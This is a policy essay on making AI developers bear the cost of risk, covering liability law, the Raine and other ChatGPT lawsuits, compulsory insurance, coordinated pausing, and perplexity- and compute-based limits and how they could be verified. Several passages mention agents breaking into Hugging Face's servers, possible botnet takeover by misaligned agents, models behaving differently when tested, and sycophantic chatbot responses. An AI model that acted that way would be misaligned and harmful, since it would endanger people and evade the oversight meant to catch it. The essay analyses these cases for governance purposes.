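A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to act on its own tests, even if no authority has to approve the release. If courts made the developer in the release calculation pay for all the harm from a disaster, it would stop the release at any risk above 0.4%, instead of 4%. The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face can also sue over a model that the company never sold.

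The amount the developer expects to pay depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a company pays if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts can add punitive damages to compensation to punish the company and deter others.

Strict liability makes the most difference for a careful company with a dangerous product. Suppose a developer runs every test a reasonable company would run, adds the usual safeguards, and releases a model that still has a 1% risk of causing a disaster. If the disaster happens, the developer may owe nothing under negligence law. Only strict liability gives it a financial reason to ask whether it should release the model.

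American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to two such activities, blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts also apply a form of strict liability to defective products, and many of the people suing OpenAI rely on this.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), filed for the family, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and gave him encouragement and information that contributed to his death. He was using GPT-4o but died before OpenAI released the sycophantic update of late April, so the case concerns earlier versions.

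Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but Altman allegedly moved the launch to 13 May, which cut months of planned safety testing to one week. When safety staff asked for more time to look for ways the model could cause harm, he allegedly overruled them. The complaint quotes an unnamed employee who said, "We basically failed at the process."

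They also allege that OpenAI had plenty of evidence of danger while Adam was using ChatGPT. Its moderation system, which scans messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations. The lawyers say OpenAI could have ended them because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

Another allegation concerns changes to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Until May 2024, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI told it instead to offer support and crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company also removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content, though it still told the model not to encourage self-harm. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, these changes turned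 the case from one about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct. The plaintiffs' lawyers say OpenAI made the 2024 change to keep people using the product, but there is a reasonable argument for it, since a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

No court had publicly ruled on these allegations by early December 2026. The lawyers attribute the one-week schedule to press reports, not internal records. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same claim and quotes the same employee, so it adds little independent support.

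Even if the schedule was as short as the family says, more time might not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o got a perfect score on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but the lawyers infer that the test used single questions. More testing of that kind would probably have produced the same score. In results OpenAI published in August 2025, GPT-4o's score fell to 73.5% in longer conversations.

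It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of the weakness. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The lawyers argue that OpenAI either discovered this in the shortened tests and launched anyway, or learned it in the following months and kept the model on sale. Only in the first case would OpenAI have ignored a bad test result before release.

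### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts he had years before using it. OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

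OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public couldn't read them, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Both accounts of the chats may be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still say something dangerous afterwards, which is how OpenAI described the weakness in long conversations. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the case, because his parents argue that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the only one. But those thoughts make it harder to prove what would have happened without ChatGPT.

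In the reported parts of its answer, OpenAI discusses the cause of Adam's death much more than the launch schedule. If the case goes to trial, emails and test plans from May 2024 could show whether safety staff asked for a delay and what Altman said.

### Where the lawsuits stood in December 2026

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all the suits concerned deaths; five of the eight discussed in the request for coordination did, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Ten months later, there was no public sign of a verdict or a trial date in Raine.

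On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

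Another family sued that month over the death of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who had allegedly followed ChatGPT's plan for coming off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI said she had used a model it had since discontinued. The company removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after she died. Removing a model protects future users but doesn't end any liability for earlier harm.

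A Florida case tests whether victims can use product liability at all. Survivors and families of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University say ChatGPT helped the accused gunman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court agrees that ChatGPT isn't a product, the plaintiffs would lose the claims that don't require proof of carelessness. The argument about criminals matters more for the dangers that developers test for, because hackers and terrorists would also be third parties.

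Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, faced such a suit before OpenAI did. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others. Families may have received money sooner by settling, but no jury decided whether the product was defective.

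So far, these cases don't show that damages are large enough to change a release decision. At OpenAI's September 2026 rate of sales, a $100 million award would equal about 18 hours of revenue. Hundreds of such awards would matter far more, and each new suit makes them more likely. The Raines also want a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide methods and letting an independent monitor audit OpenAI every quarter. Such an order could restrict future models directly, however much OpenAI earned from them.

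The lawsuits may already have changed OpenAI's behaviour. It introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said the company was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which address the weakness at the centre of the case. But journalists, doctors and regulators were also pressing OpenAI, so we can't tell how much of this the lawsuits caused.

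### A developer that can't pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a release has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion, and the developer would gain $3 billion. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold the model back. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most that amount, so its expected damages are at most $1 billion. It would still expect to profit by at least $2 billion from the release.

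This developer stops only if the risk is above 3%, although the expected harm exceeds its gain at any risk above 0.3%. Because the company would already lose everything in a disaster, neither a stricter legal standard nor the threat of punitive damages afterward can deter it.

A company with only $10 billion in assets would face even less in expected damages for the same release, at most $0.1 billion. Liability therefore restrains rich developers more than poor ones, which could give a reckless start-up an advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth more than $1 trillion in late 2026, but much of that value would disappear after a disaster and so could not be used to compensate victims.

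### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that shows the developer was also risking a disaster too large to compensate, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

In the example of the $100 billion company, the disaster would cause $900 billion of harm that the developer couldn't pay for. At a 1% risk, that leaves $9 billion of expected harm out of the developer's expected costs. Suppose the release also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger, and that at most one of the two events happens. Punitive damages of $45 billion for the smaller accident would add the missing $9 billion (0.2 × 45 = 9). The developer would then expect to pay $10 billion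 in total and would give up the $3 billion release.

The Hugging Face attack seems a better candidate for such damages than the Raine case, because a powerful model breaking into another company's servers during a test gives some indication of what a more capable model might do. It is terrible when a chatbot fails a suicidal teenager, but that is weaker evidence that the chatbot could cause a trillion-dollar disaster.

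Weil's proposal has several problems:

- There may be no smaller accident. If its chance were only 5%, the court would have to award $180 billion to cover the missing risk, which is more than the company has. An award of $100 billion would still be enough to stop this particular release, but if the first serious accident is the disaster itself, the proposal does nothing.
- Courts would have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. Experts disagree enormously about such risks, and a jury that believed the wrong expert could bankrupt a harmless company.
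- American law makes very large awards difficult. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $100 million of damage, $45 billion would be 450 times that amount.
- Developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. A company could train its agents to avoid minor break-ins that victims would notice, for example, without changing what they would do with a chance to take over a whole network.

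Weil accepts that the last of these is a real danger. He proposes tying punitive damages to how closely the two risks are connected. If the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the disaster much less likely, the developer would pay a lot in punitive damages. If it would have made no difference to the disaster, the developer would pay none. This improves developers' incentives, but it also requires the court to estimate another uncertain number.

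In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that lawmakers would adopt his ideas. He also wants strict liability, because current law usually requires victims to prove negligence.

Other researchers expect less from the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk. It also uses what the developer already knows about its own model, which a regulator would have to find out. But for the largest disasters, liability works only if someone pays in advance, so his argument depends heavily on reforms that courts and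 lawmakers haven't adopted.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay for risk before anyone is hurt. In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed requiring developers to buy more liability insurance as their models' potentially dangerous capabilities increase.

If the company with $100 billion in assets had to buy another $200 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $2 billion at a 1% risk. That premium and the company's own expected damages of $1 billion would cancel out the $3 billion gain. With more cover, the release would lose money.

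The insurer would also have a strong reason to examine the developer's tests, because it would pay if they missed a danger and the model caused harm. For the same reason, it is less likely to be lenient than a private certifier. It could charge less for a model with better safeguards, or refuse to cover a model. If the law required insurance, a refusal would block the release much as a licensing authority could.

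However, insurers usually base prices on past claims, and there have been no AI disasters to learn from. An insurer that charged as if the risk were 0.1% would collect only $0.2 billion for this cover, and the release would become profitable again. Insurance could also make the developer less careful, because somebody else would pay for an accident. The price has to depend on what the developer does, so the insurer needs good information before each launch.

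Insurers can go bankrupt too. Hurricane Katrina cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money, so they probably couldn't cover a $1 trillion disaster without government help. A government guarantee would ensure that victims got paid, but unless developers paid a fair price for it, taxpayers would be subsidising dangerous releases.

Weil's version would also need independent testers. If a developer's premium rises when its model scores higher on a hacking test, the developer has the same reason to test badly as one that faces a ban.

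### When a test result becomes evidence

Liability can also discourage testing, because victims can use the results in court. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4o fell from 100% to 73.5% when it tested the model on longer conversations. The Raines' lawyers argue that this fall shows that the earlier tests created an "illusion of perfect safety". If OpenAI had never tested longer conversations, or had not published the result, the lawyers would have had less evidence.

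Whether this discourages a developer from testing depends mainly on what the developer would do with a bad result. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and a faulty model has a 50% chance of causing harm that leads to a lawsuit. If the developer didn't know about the fault, it pays $2 billion. If its records show that it knew and released the model anyway, it pays $5 billion, including punitive damages.

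| | The fault costs $0.2 billion to fix | The fault costs $3 billion to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without testing | $100 million | $100 million |
| What the developer does if a test finds the fault | Fixes it | Releases anyway, because it expects to pay $2.5 billion in damages |
| Expected cost with testing | $20 million | $250 million |

The developer has a good reason to test when a defect would be cheap to repair, but it is better off not knowing about a defect whose repair would mean a long delay. Liability therefore discourages testing most when commercial pressure would have led the developer to ignore the result.

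A company can also test without leaving a clear record. It might ask staff to report concerns by phone, or have its lawyers commission the tests so it can argue the results are confidential legal advice. Staff who fear a plaintiff will read their messages may write that a model "felt off" instead of saying what is wrong. Vague wording protects the company in court, but it also makes the warning easier for executives to dismiss.

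Not testing also has legal risks. A central claim in the Raine case is that OpenAI tested too little, and a jury might well consider that negligent. Strict liability further reduces the advantage of ignorance, because a company can owe compensation for a defective design whether or not it knew about the defect. But ignorance can still protect a company from punitive damages, which usually depend on what the company knew.

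### How to keep developers testing

A law could make the tests compulsory, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable models. A developer then couldn't avoid creating a damaging record by choosing not to test. But lawmakers and regulators have to know which tests to require, and a list written in early 2024 could easily have left out long conversations with suicidal teenagers.

A law could also protect developers that test their models and disclose the results. For example, it could stop plaintiffs from using a test result to seek punitive damages if the developer promptly reported the result to an authority and then fixed the fault or held the model back. Victims would still get ordinary compensation. American courts already follow a similar principle for repairs. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, plaintiffs generally can't use that change to prove earlier negligence,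 because companies might otherwise put off repairs.

The protection should cover discovering a fault, but not releasing the model despite it. Otherwise, a developer could report a 5% risk of disaster on Monday, launch the model on Tuesday, and face less liability simply because it had filed the report.

If a developer skipped a test that its competitors normally run, the judge could also tell the jury to assume that the model would have failed it. In the example, the company that skipped testing would then also owe $5 billion if a faulty model caused harm, so its expected cost would rise to $250 million. Skipping tests would no longer save it money, provided that the court could establish which tests a developer should have run.

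## Proposals for developers to stop together

Fines, licences and damages make it more expensive to release a dangerous model, whereas an agreement among developers would reduce the revenue a company loses by holding one back. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, but if the rivals stop too, they will have no better model to offer those customers.

Suppose $1.7 billion of the $2 billion at stake in the release calculation comes from customers who would otherwise choose a competitor. If every competitor also stopped, the developer would lose only $0.3 billion by stopping. A developer that cared only about money would then stop at any risk above 0.6% (0.3/50), rather than above 4%. A joint stop also prevents more harm, because no rival releases a system that could cause the same disaster.

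However, each company would do even better if the others stopped and it didn't. At a 1% risk, it could still expect to gain $1.5 billion by breaking the agreement. Nobody can hide a public release, but secret training is harder to detect, so the penalty for it would have to be larger. Developers therefore need to agree on what triggers a stop, how to check that everyone has stopped, and what the penalty for cheating will be.

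### Coordinated pausing step by step

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described an early scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
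4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. If that had counted as a failed test under a joint pause agreement, Anthropic would have paused work on similar models and notified OpenAI and Google. They would have paused too until they had safeguards such as filters that met an agreed standard. Instead, Anthropic acted alone in restricting its model, and by June OpenAI was selling a model with roughly similar skills to the general public.

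Shevlane and colleagues worried that warning rivals about a dangerous result might make them speed up. Coordinated pausing reduces this problem because a rival that gets the warning has to stop as well.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

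A voluntary joint pause is closest to what happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work, but at different times and on their own terms. An agreement between developers could set a penalty in advance. A shared auditor could apply the same tests to every company without showing one company's results to another. Only a law would bind a company that refused to take part.

Every version makes false alarms more expensive, because each one stops all the participating developers instead of one. Suppose five developers each test four safe models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing the model. The chance of at least one false alarm a year is then 64% (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). A quick second test by a different tester would keep most of these pauses short, as long as it didn't share the first test's flaws.

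A joint pause also changes developers' incentives to report test results. A company whose model fails a safety test loses less if its rivals must stop too, so it has less reason to hide the result. But a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause that holds back the leader, and could be tempted to report an ambiguous result as a failure.

### The competition-law problem

American law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised each other to keep their best models off the market, their promise could look like such an agreement, even if they made it for safety reasons. Customers who paid more as a result could sue for three times their losses.

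A safety motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts have reason to be suspicious, since companies can also agree to be less safe. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the case was settled.

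Alaga and Schuett thought competition law was a particularly important obstacle to their scheme. The version in which developers agree among themselves is probably the riskiest. A shared auditor would reduce the exchange of commercial secrets, but the companies would still have agreed to stop together. The version required by law largely avoids the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

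Without a new law, developers can publish their test results, develop common ways of testing, and each decide independently to pause. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. If they want to make a firm joint commitment to hold back products, they would be much safer with an antitrust exemption from Congress.

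### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
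- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei wants developers to slow down, which he says doesn't mean halting training. He said he changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

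He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own development, and pacing in general. A law would solve the competition problem and bind companies that hadn't volunteered.

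OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But they may have meant different things by slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would be much easier to check than a limit on training, but companies could still use dangerous models internally.

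Anthropic also told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to its prospectus as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The disclaimer may just be a legal precaution, and Anthropic did delay a training run in November. But a rival deciding whether to slow down could hardly rely on the call as evidence that Anthropic would do the same.

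### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they had made specific progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example he gave was a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

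Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability p, its score for that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average of these scores over a large amount of text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to that average, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

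The score describes a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. OpenAI measured the score on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The perplexities in the table are correct only if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
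| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Recent models | Transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that OpenAI tested on open maths problems | Groundbreaking results |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Future models | Further transformative skills, which Pachocki can't predict |

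These differences look small. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 raises the typical (geometric average) probability of the correct token from 37% to 40%. A limit would therefore need precise measurement.

Pachocki is particularly worried about AI systems that improve pretraining. He has watched OpenAI's models solve one open maths problem after another, and he thinks a similar flood of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with those discoveries.

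A perplexity limit could stop a developer earlier than a failed danger test would. Developers can track perplexity during training, so they could see that a model was approaching the limit and stop before it learned a dangerous skill. Stopping that early could also prevent harm inside the company.

But perplexity doesn't reflect many gains in capability. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capabilities without lowering perplexity. A 2023 agreement among developers not to go much below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

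Comparing companies is also difficult. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and each model's token scores add up to 300. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400 smaller ones, their averages are 1.0 and 0.75, and the lower average makes the second model look much better. Dividing each total by the passage's length in bytes would remove this difference. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test text and method of dividing it, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which thezvi quotes. Other companies don't have that text, and they could run a shared test only if somebody kept it out of their training data.

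Google DeepMind researchers say that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki admits that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and that small improvements near it could bring large gains in intelligence.

The biggest gap in Pachocki's proposal is that it doesn't define the limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He also didn't say who would measure compliance, what would happen to a company that crossed the limit, or who would decide that monitoring had improved enough to continue. If each developer made that last decision alone, commercial pressure would affect it much as it affects the decision to release a model.

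Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman backed the idea and linked it to the White House Accord, whose signatories had agreed to develop safety standards. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a perplexity limit adopted under it would still depend on each company's goodwill.

### How outsiders could check a limit

A large training run needs a lot of computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily than ideas. Suppose they know that a company has 100,000 chips, that each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that training normally uses about 40% of that speed. The company could perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days. If an agreement capped training runs at that amount, inspectors could compare the chips' recorded use with the runs the company had declared. They could detect a large undeclared run this way, but a company might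 cheat by using chips the inspectors didn't know about or by describing training as work for customers.

Inspecting data centres helps to find missing chips. 100,000 chips, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, need about 150 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from a power company or a satellite. Inspectors could also compare the equipment with purchase records. But a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and a company might rent capacity elsewhere.

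Measuring computing power also doesn't account for better methods. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and thought about 80% of it came from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A cap on the growth of computing power might have done little to prevent the acceleration.

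Inspectors can measure capabilities directly by rerunning tests. They would catch a company that reported a false score, but only if they had the right model. A developer could hand over a weaker version or keep a stronger one secret. A digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from all the numbers in the model, would show whether the company uses the model the inspectors tested, but it can't reveal a secret one. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

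Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors also check how a developer trained a model. The developer would save copies of the weights during training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to confirm that they led from one copy to the next. This could expose a false account of a training run, but only if inspectors already knew about the run from chip records or another source.

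Evaluators inside the company can notice what measurements miss, such as a secret project or a team that ignores a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. A company that cheats could still hide information from them, but it would then need its staff to keep quiet, its chip records to be consistent and its test results to look plausible, all at once.

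### The evaluators at Anthropic

By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers and office space at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined deletions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was deleted.

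Anthropic planned three levels of access for evaluators, with METR at the highest. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which was checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, started at that level. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators.

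"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, but he still prefers six evaluators to none. Six may be enough to answer one narrow question, such as whether the company has crossed an agreed limit, if they know which models exist.

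Another problem is that the public may have to take the evaluators' word. METR's review of Anthropic's research speed, though separate from the embedded programme, shows the difficulty. According to Infobae, METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the deletions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

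This concern is reasonable, but it would matter less for a joint limit. Competitors would mainly need to know whether Anthropic had stayed within the limit, not how it trained its models. Evaluators could measure perplexity without seeing a model's design. But competitors would have to trust the evaluators completely, and each company now chooses its own. A body that all the developers chose together, or that a government appointed, would be more convincing.

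### Is a joint slowdown needed or wise?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. One argument for his view is that each developer can already delay a model when it finds a problem, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Another is that a joint pause would also stop companies whose models had no such problem. But a developer is least likely to delay a model on its own when a rival is close behind and the danger falls on other people, and a joint pause is meant for that situation.

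Slowing down also delays defences. Pachocki wrote in September that the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect them from other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. Whether this argument justifies speed depends on whether defenders get the new model well before attackers do.

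A joint limit could also become a cartel. If the leading companies agree not to train better models, they can spend less on competing and charge more for the models they have. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company was ahead in the competition he wanted to slow. A freeze would tend to preserve that lead. This is a strong reason not to let the leading companies write the rules alone, even if Amodei is sincere and right about the danger.

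An agreement that restricted only dangerous training and left companies free to compete on price would do less damage to competition than a broader one. Applying the limit only above a set capability level would also reduce the damage, because smaller companies could continue to catch up until they reached that level. An expiry date would help too, since developers would have to justify the limit again to keep it.

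### China and the American government

President Trump rejected the call to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with the call. Trump's refusal matters more because American developers probably can't make a firm agreement without help from his administration or Congress.

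A year-long American pause could let China take the lead, which is a serious concern. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing to short pauses, or to a slower pace that still kept them ahead. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and prevent the theft of American models, so that companies could slow down without falling behind.

Those policies may make Chinese cooperation harder. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". A developer that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it behind while its rival also restricts its supply of chips. It might accept a limit set above the level of both countries' current models, which would leave it room to catch up.

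By late September, the two governments had agreed to start talking. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help if an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company and Beijing suspected an American government attack. But the announcement doesn't commit either country to limit its models or let inspectors into its data centres.

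Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so part of a joint limit would be easy to check. Anyone who downloads a model can measure its perplexity on new text without the developer's permission. Unpublished models would still need inspection, and each government would worry that the other's inspectors were spies.

The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, calls for a United Nations process for checking frontier AI that draws on experience from arms control. It also proposes giving an international body the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. A neutral body would be easier for China to accept than one designed by American companies. But the United States and China would both have to give it access. Negotiating that could take years, while Pachocki thinks AI could start to transform pretraining research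 in 2027.
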